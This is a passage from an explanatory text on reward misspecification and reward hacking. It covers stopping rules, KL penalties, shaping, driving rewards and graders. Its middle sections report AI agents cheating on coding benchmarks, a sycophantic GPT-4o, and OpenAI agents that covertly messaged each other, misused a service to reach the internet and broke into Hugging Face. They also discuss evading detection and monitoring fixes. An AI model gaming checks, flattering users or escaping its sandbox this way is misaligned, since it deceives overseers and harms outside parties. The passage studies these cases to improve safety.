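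Developers can apply the same five steps to reinforcement learning, with a reward in place of the loss. The next table uses Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold reward under reinforcement learning, with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. The proxy reward is assumed to equal √KL because their proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to √KL at large distances.

| Check | KL | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
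|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 0.19 |

With a patience of 2, a rule based on the gold reward ends the run at the fifth check and keeps the third checkpoint. With a rule based on the proxy, training continues until the budget runs out, because the proxy reward reaches a new high at every check. If the budget runs out at the seventh check, the developers keep a checkpoint that has lost 86 percent of the gain in gold reward.

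The overshoot doesn't have to be very long to erase the whole gain. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so √KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under their formula, the gain is gone when √KL reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which takes about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak.

Scoring the policy on held-out prompts would show whether it had memorised its training prompts, but the same reward model would overrate the same kinds of answer on both. The pneumonia study had a similar weakness, since all three of its image sets came from the same two institutions.

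A useful selection measure therefore has to be wrong in different cases from the proxy. Careful human judgements or a stronger grader may meet this requirement, though a grader trained on the same comparisons as the proxy could have the same biases.

The measure also has to be precise enough to show a decline. If people compare 400 answers from a checkpoint with answers from a fixed baseline, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 10 points, but not to locate the peak exactly, because neighbouring checkpoints hardly differ there. For the same reason, stopping slightly before or after the peak does little harm.

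Finally, developers have to keep the measure out of training. Once they add it to the reward, or use it to choose among hundreds of runs, they are optimising it too and need another measure to check it against.

### The KL penalty as a stopping device

Developers who lack a good selection measure can instead limit how far the policy moves. With a KL penalty, the policy moves outwards only while another unit of KL brings more proxy reward than it costs. It settles where

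slope of the proxy reward against KL = penalty coefficient.

In the example above, the proxy reward is √KL, which has a slope of 1/(2√KL). Three different coefficients then give:

| Penalty coefficient | KL where the policy settles | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.98 |

All three results lie on the same curve as the unpenalised run. The penalty coefficient only sets how far along the curve the policy goes, and you can't tell from the proxy reward that 0.2 is the best of the three.

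The example assumes that the penalty leaves the curve unchanged, and Gao and colleagues found this when they varied the penalty in their set-up. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, but did not measurably improve it at any given KL. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, so the penalised policies looked better than they were. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

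They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also discourages updates that move the policy far from its recent version. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

The result is compatible with the traffic and epidemic simulations, in which training with a KL penalty did far better than training without one, because stopping early might have done just as well. But the χ² penalty did better than the KL penalty in those simulations, so a penalty based on another distance may improve the trade-off. Even the KL penalty has a practical advantage over a stopping rule, since it still constrains the policy when nobody is checking the run.

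### A geometric account of the peak

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs only the proxy reward and a bound on its error. As in the proof that nearly all proxies are hackable, a policy's visit counts are its coordinates, and θ is the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest.

The possible policies form a region with flat sides and sharp corners, and each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. The policy starts inside the region, and training moves it in the proxy's direction. As long as θ, the angle between this direction and the true reward's, is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a flat side, for instance because the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then moves along that side in whichever direction still raises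 the proxy fastest. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward begins to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let φ be the angle between the path along the side and the proxy's own direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its steepest possible rate. The true reward's direction could lie a further θ away, so in the worst case the true reward changes at cos(θ + φ) times its own steepest rate. This is negative when θ + φ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same condition as

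cos φ < sin θ.

Developers can measure the left-hand side without knowing the true reward. They should stop as soon as

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible rate of gain.

For example, if θ is 40 degrees, sin θ is about 0.64. Along a side at 30 degrees, the proxy rises at 0.87 times its steepest rate. This is above 0.64, so training can continue: even in the worst case, the true reward rises at 0.34 times its own steepest rate. Along a side at 70 degrees, the proxy rises at only 0.34 times its steepest rate, which is below 0.64. Training should stop before taking that path, because the true reward could be falling at 0.34 times its steepest rate.

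Under steepest ascent, which ordinary training roughly approximates, the same amount of change in behaviour raises the proxy score by less and less as training goes on, so later training is riskier. A patience rule would not detect this, because it depends on whether the score is still improving, not on how much the behaviour has to change for each improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees. They generated pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and made proxies by blending it with the other. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward fell after its peak. Their early-stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

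The loss occurs because the rule stops training when any true reward within θ of the proxy would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. On the 70-degree side in the example, the true reward could have been rising at 0.87 times its steepest rate. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

The rule also needs an upper bound on θ. If the bound is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Developers could estimate θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but that again requires an independent measure. The distance is also hard to calculate, because estimating visit counts for a large system takes a lot of computation and is imprecise. For language models, the geometry is probably more useful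 for explaining the peak than for finding it.

### Benchmark scores that rise through cheating

Developers of coding models often use a benchmark as the selection measure. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check its fixes. Programmers fixed these bugs years ago, so an agent that can find their fixes doesn't have to write its own.

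The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, includes two curves of the SWE-bench Verified score during reinforcement learning. For both, the team had removed the usual traces of later fixes from the training environments. For only one, it also blocked commands that tried to download the original projects and told the agent that these commands were prohibited.

Without the block, the agent learned new ways to retrieve the correct fixes as it became more capable, so the score on that curve combines skill at fixing bugs with skill at finding the answers. With the block, the agent learned to work longer, and its average turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The team inspected records of its work by hand and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating.

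An early-stopping rule based on the curve from the unblocked run would have counted better retrieval as progress, and could have kept the checkpoint that was best at retrieval. Comparing the two curves reveals the problem but doesn't measure the cheating precisely, because the two runs also trained the model differently. A cleaner test would score the same checkpoints with and without the block. Both comparisons can expose only loopholes that the developers already know how to close.

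The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar fault. The official SWE-bench environments still contained the correct fixes, which hadn't been properly deleted, so a model could learn to look them up in training and then do the same in the benchmark. Xiaomi updated its copy of the benchmark and cleaned its own training environments.

Such faults are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history, and without them it would have scored about 61 percent.

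The same researchers built BenchJack, an automated tool that searches a benchmark for ways to score well without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, including ones for software engineering, web browsing and desktop computing. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, and on nine of the ten benchmarks its exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

BenchJack is designed to search for exploits, so these results show how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how often ordinary models cheat on them. Many of the flaws are fixable. On four benchmarks without fatal design faults, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found and repaired flaws, reducing the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. That figure covers only the exploits their tool could find, and a stronger model might find others.

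A score can be misleading even if the model didn't intend to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that a measurement is no longer valid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. It added that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that do the task as intended. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several checkpoints can therefore reject the one that best followed the task's intent.

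### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

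| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts by the same model. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

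METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerously capable. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also warned that a drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, because the models might have learned to evade detection. For the same reason, developers who choose checkpoints for their low rate of detected cheating could end up with a model that hides its cheating well.

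### The release of a sycophantic GPT-4o

A flawed selection measure can also lead a company to release the wrong model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

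OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That was an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

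Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to check this against, so the testers' impressions were the only reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

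The A/B test was a weak check because it was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people could therefore do well in both training and the test. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were valuable because they came from a different source.

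The warning was less clear at the time than it looks now. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A company that stopped for every such doubt would also hold back some good updates. OpenAI still promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

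### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI again continued training despite warnings, some from its security systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning runs in May and June for several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many training environments, it had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other. The agents left each other messages and reached the internet anyway by misusing an internal service for installing software.

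An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI's August technical report describes the decisions that followed. On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar misuse during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

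By July 8, the agents had set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their evaluation tasks. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, after a security alert, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI resumed after the failure in early July. Its own documents say it resumed evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), reporting on a talk by two of the company's researchers, says OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and "resumed training". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also says it "proceeded with training". OpenAI stopped all training related to the research model on July 25, about two months after its staff first noticed the misuse.

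Whether training continued matters because the reward was reinforcing some of the misconduct. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This would have appeared as an improvement on a graph of the average reward. OpenAI says that such reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour, but not that it caused the break-in.

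The agents' beliefs about the metric also affected when they stopped working. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but many continued for days because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores. The company is now expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

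OpenAI has also changed how staff decide when to stop. It already had software that monitored the agents' written reasoning, but had not applied it to those evaluations. The company estimates that the current version, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to prove that a run is dangerous before pausing it, though this will sometimes interrupt harmless work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

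## Writing a reward function by hand

Most flaws in a reward arise when a designer writes it, although a good stopping rule can later limit the harm they cause. For a robot, a car or a game-playing agent, a reward is usually a short formula or a few dozen lines of code. The designer chooses what to count and gives each item a weight. If the agent would rarely succeed by chance, the designer adds smaller rewards for progress towards success. The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does, revises the reward and trains again.

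Even choosing what to count is hard. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists things that a self-driving car's reward might have to include: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Passengers, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently, and the right weights may vary by region.

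### What a crash costs in kilometres

The weights in a reward function set how much of one outcome makes up for another. Suppose a reward gives a car 10 points per kilometre and takes away 200 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a safe drive earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns 50 − 200 = −150, and a car that stays parked earns 0. Because 20 kilometres of driving makes up for a crash, this reward favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per 20 kilometres, even though its ranking of the three outcomes seems sensible. To favour driving only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of 10 million. If the penalty were only 20, a crash halfway would earn 30 points, more than staying parked.

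Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on published rewards. It covers two of their eight sanity checks. The other six look for unsafe hints, loopholes, missing items, items counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete task descriptions. The team applied the checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, usually with help from their authors. Nine of the 10 gave enough detail to calculate the scores.

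Seven of those nine rewards gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway than to one that never leaves its parking space. The other two ranked these correctly but still allowed far too much risk. Knox and colleagues compared all nine with a rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States, and none required safer driving than that. Even the strictest allowed crashes at 2,000 times the estimated rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road standards don't apply to it.

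A designer might have a reason to set the crash penalty too low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty its best option may be to stay still, and it would then never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives passably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward includes a realistic crash penalty.

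These checks take little more than arithmetic, but others are harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward. It argues that nobody can check by hand whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

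### Hints that pay on every lap

An agent rewarded only at its destination may wander for a very long time before it first arrives. Designers therefore add small rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, a practice called reward shaping. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers did this. For example, they rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely, and none explained which part of its reward was the goal and which part was a hint.

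A reward meant as a hint can replace the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the mathematics of reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few states, and three are enough to show it.

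Suppose the bicycle can go from A to B to C, getting closer to the target with each move. From C it can enter the target, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the ride, or return to A. All other moves give a reward of −1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from A to B or from B to C.

| Move | Original reward | Plain bonus | Bonus from a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
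| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, a lap earns 6 − 3 = 3 points. Each extra lap before entering the target adds another 3, so the agent's best plan is to keep circling. In the last column, the agent also loses 6 points for going back, which removes this incentive. A lap then scores −3 overall, as it did before the designer added any hints.

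### Why a difference in potential is safe

The last column comes from a formula that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a hill. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6. The agent gains 3 for each step up and loses 6 when it drops from C to A.

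Now add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term goes to zero, so the total is again −Φ(s₀).

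The condition on the final state is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaping bonus makes the first ending appear to be worth 1,000 and the second 110. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, including when the designer cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in an episode that continues.

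Some learning methods keep a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these methods, the bonus has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and giving no bonus. A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. A guess close to the best achievable future reward makes learning easy. A guess that is far too low can make the agent take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time, so a hint that is safe in Ng's sense can still be a bad one.

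Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward, including any mistakes in that ranking. No potential would have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because circling was the best policy under the game's score. A hackable proxy remains hackable after shaping, and a well-chosen potential may lead the agent to the loophole sooner.

### What trial and error does to a reward

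Instead of using the theorem, most designers write a plausible reward function, train an agent and adjust the numbers until the agent does what they want. All eight driving teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process described working this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

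They then studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for the game has just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

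Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, repeated the training with different settings, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure over the whole of training. How well a reward worked depended heavily on the settings. When the discount factor or the learning rate changed, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward did very badly with a discount factor of 0.99 but scored at least four times as high with 0.8. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one agent may therefore be fitting it to that agent's settings. Using the tuned reward to compare algorithms is also unfair, because it suits whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning.

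Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true measure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 percent did, so 53 percent of participants had written a reward that failed in at least some layouts. One participant submitted these values:

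| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under the rewards in this table is to drink forever. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 on almost every step, while a trip to the food risks a run of −1s if it gets thirsty on the way. This kind of mistake was the most common. The table looks reasonable as a ranking of situations, since being fed and watered is best and being hungry and thirsty is worst, and most participants (83 percent) judged how good each situation was in isolation. Only 30 percent remarked on how rewards add up over time.

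Nearly all participants (97 percent) also added hints, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true measure alone. Booth and colleagues report that 68 percent of those whose rewards worked in the easiest layouts overfitted their rewards. That is, a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because participants had tried about four rewards each. The finding that half the rewards encoded the wrong task is more troubling. The participants were mostly students with an hour for the task. Professionals would have longer, but they would also face harder tasks than a 4-by-4 grid, usually without a known measure of success.

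Knox and colleagues accept some revisions to a reward. If watching the agent teaches a designer something about what they want, the reward should change to match. The designer can also change hints freely, provided they keep them separate from the goal.

### Penalties and hard limits

A designer who finds a loophole can penalize its use or forbid it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, compares the two approaches in a setting simple enough to calculate the results exactly. A cleaning robot operates on a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, and the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

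Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under a rug, or into the robot's hands, where it may still be when the episode ends. If the cost is the number of rugs used plus one for dirt still in hand at the end, then

proxy gain = true reward + cost.

Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone, and it covered two pieces and delivered none. A second agent, which lost 2 points for each unit of cost, covered none and delivered two. The sensor's final count was 23 out of a possible 24 for both agents.

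The result is weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks. The second agent trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, and half of each batch it learned from came from 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without cheating. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote those recordings and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level, so the recordings probably explain much of the improvement. The second agent also finished holding a piece of dirt, one of the two kinds of cheating the penalty was meant to stop.

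Discounting may have contributed to that. Picking up a piece earns 1 point immediately, but the 2-point penalty for not delivering it comes only at the end. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 14 steps away is worth less than 1 point now. An agent can therefore gain overall by picking up dirt it will never deliver, if it does so early enough. An agent will accept a weighted penalty whenever the proxy reward for doing so is larger. The driving rewards had the same weakness, since the reward for a few kilometres of progress could outweigh the penalty for a crash.

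A hard limit has no price. If the designer stops the episode or blocks the action once the cost reaches K, the accounting identity gives

true reward ≥ proxy gain − K

in every episode, not just on average. With K = 0, all the progress that the sensor reports is real. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a limit, and the rule might be awkward to enforce for undelivered dirt, which counts as a violation only at the last step.

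Both methods also depend on knowing every way to cheat. The identity holds because the designer of this simple world could list everything that can happen to a piece of dirt. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge of the grid, the cost would not include it and the guarantee would fail. For a car, a limit of zero crashes would mean never driving, so someone would still have to choose an acceptable risk and estimate whether the car was within it. Hard limits seem best suited to specific acts that software can detect and that are never worthwhile, and weights to downsides that people are willing to trade against other goals.

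### Rewards drafted by a language model

Tuning a reward by hand is slow, and a language model can take over much of the work. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained a policy on each one, scored the policies with a separate measure of success, and showed GPT-4 the best reward with a summary of how the value of each of its parts had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more. Each search ran for five rounds, and the system ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates.

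The researchers tried it on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. On 24 of the tasks, the rewards it found matched or beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards. Many of them had little correlation with the experts' versions. When GPT-4 saw only the success score, without the summary of the reward's parts, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Starting from a human-written reward helped in every case the researchers tried, even when that reward was poor. They suspect that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them.

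Eureka automated the search for hints but relied on the researchers to choose the goal. They already had a measure of success for every task, and the system used it to pick the best candidates. An error in that measure would have affected all 400 candidates, and a wider search would have found more ways to exploit it. Language models have become better at writing code since GPT-4, but that alone does not remove the need for a good measure.

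One of the experiments shows the problem on a small scale. The success measure for a simulated humanoid rewarded running speed. When GPT-4 instead revised the reward based on a person's description of what was wrong with the robot's gait, the robot ran a little slower but more stably. Most of 20 people who compared videos preferred this gait to the faster one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

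*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the goal rather than a complete statement of it. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and makes sure it works in those, so it is weak evidence of what the designer wants in situations they never considered.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass. In use, the robot encounters lava, which the written reward does not cover, and the shortest route runs through it.

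The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of ground. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w a guess at the weights they should have written. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the guess was beforehand. The vector φ̃ lists the feature totals that the robot would collect on the designer's test maps if it followed w̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if the guess were right. β measures the designer's skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a guess under which everything scored highly would look more plausible than it should. A guess is therefore plausible if the written reward would have been a good choice for someone who wanted w and was looking at those maps.

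The test maps had no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. Any weight w puts on lava is therefore multiplied by zero, both in the exponential and in Z(w). The robot learns a good deal about grass and dirt from this evidence, but it remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three lava weights. The direct route takes 5 steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes 9.

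| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 (what the written reward implies) | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises the average reward also crosses it, because averaging over the guesses gives the same answer as using the average weight. The robot takes the detour only if it both accounts for its uncertainty and plans cautiously, which here means choosing the route whose worst case is least bad.

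Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps with 5 percent lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in testing gave conflicting readings, going to the target that both sensors identified rather than to lava that only one identified as a target. The method still worked when the researchers removed the lava feature and gave the robot only raw sensor readings. It performed less well when the designer's reward used a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, since some lava cells were mislabelled before the method processed them.

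Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the basic idea, because many participants wrote rewards that were right in easy layouts and wrong in hard ones. But in 17 percent of cases, the reward was wrong even in the easiest layouts. In those cases, a method that assumes the reward is right in easy layouts would lead to the wrong conclusion.

Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes. In the table, a lava weight of +10 is just as likely as −10, and a robot that plans for the worst would also avoid gold if the designer hadn't mentioned it. Adding a constant to every feature doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average, but it can change which route has the best worst case, so the designer has to pick a baseline for comparison. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the same options of planning for the worst case or comparing each state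 with some baseline.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because working out Z(w) means solving a planning problem for many possible rewards. It can find the true reward only if that reward, or something close to it, is among the weighted sums it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the most useful next step to be having the robot ask the designer about whatever it was unsure of.

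### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way of asking. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g.

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Record that policy and a reference policy at work, and pair up the recordings.
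3. Ask a person which recording in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

In the traffic simulation, for example, a person would prefer a recording of ordinary driving to one of cars parked on the entry ramp, so g has to reverse the written reward's ranking of the two. It could do this by adding points for ordinary driving or by subtracting points for parking, and the person's preference alone doesn't show which is right.

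The method favours corrections that take points away, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from giving something too much credit. Its loss has a standard term that makes the repaired reward agree with people's choices, and a penalty on g² for the recording that the person preferred. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the penalty applies to both recordings, which keeps g small for each. Both penalties fade over successive rounds, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh them if the assumption is wrong.

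The researchers tested it on the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and tomato-watering simulations, with three training runs in each. It ended up better than the reference policy in all four. After two rounds of comparisons, it did much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. Without the extra penalties, the results were worse and much less stable. Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave a useful contrast, whereas methods that keep the agent close to a reference policy need a decent one.

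However, a program generated the answers to these questions from the true reward, with some random errors, because asking experts would have cost too much. In the diabetes simulation, each recording covers 5,760 time steps, and it isn't clear that a doctor could compare two of them reliably. The repaired diabetes reward also still had a flaw that the comparisons hadn't exposed. When the researchers trained a policy on it for longer than they had during the repairs, the simulated patient's results eventually got worse.

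## Rewards learned from people and rewards checked by programs

Nobody can write a formula for whether a reply to a worried person is accurate and kind. Language model developers therefore train reward models on people's judgements, write programs that check results, or have another model apply a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets out three requirements for a grader. It has to be cheap enough to run throughout training, reflect what the user really wants, and hold up as the policy gets better at exploiting it. The team argues that most graders meet only two of these. The main kinds compare as follows:

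| Grader | What it costs | What it can judge | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Thousands of human comparisons, then little per score | Anything raters notice, including tone | Raters' habits earn points, and scores for unfamiliar answers can be badly wrong |
| Answer key or test suite | Preparing sound tests, then running them | Whether the final result passes | Some wrong or copied solutions pass |
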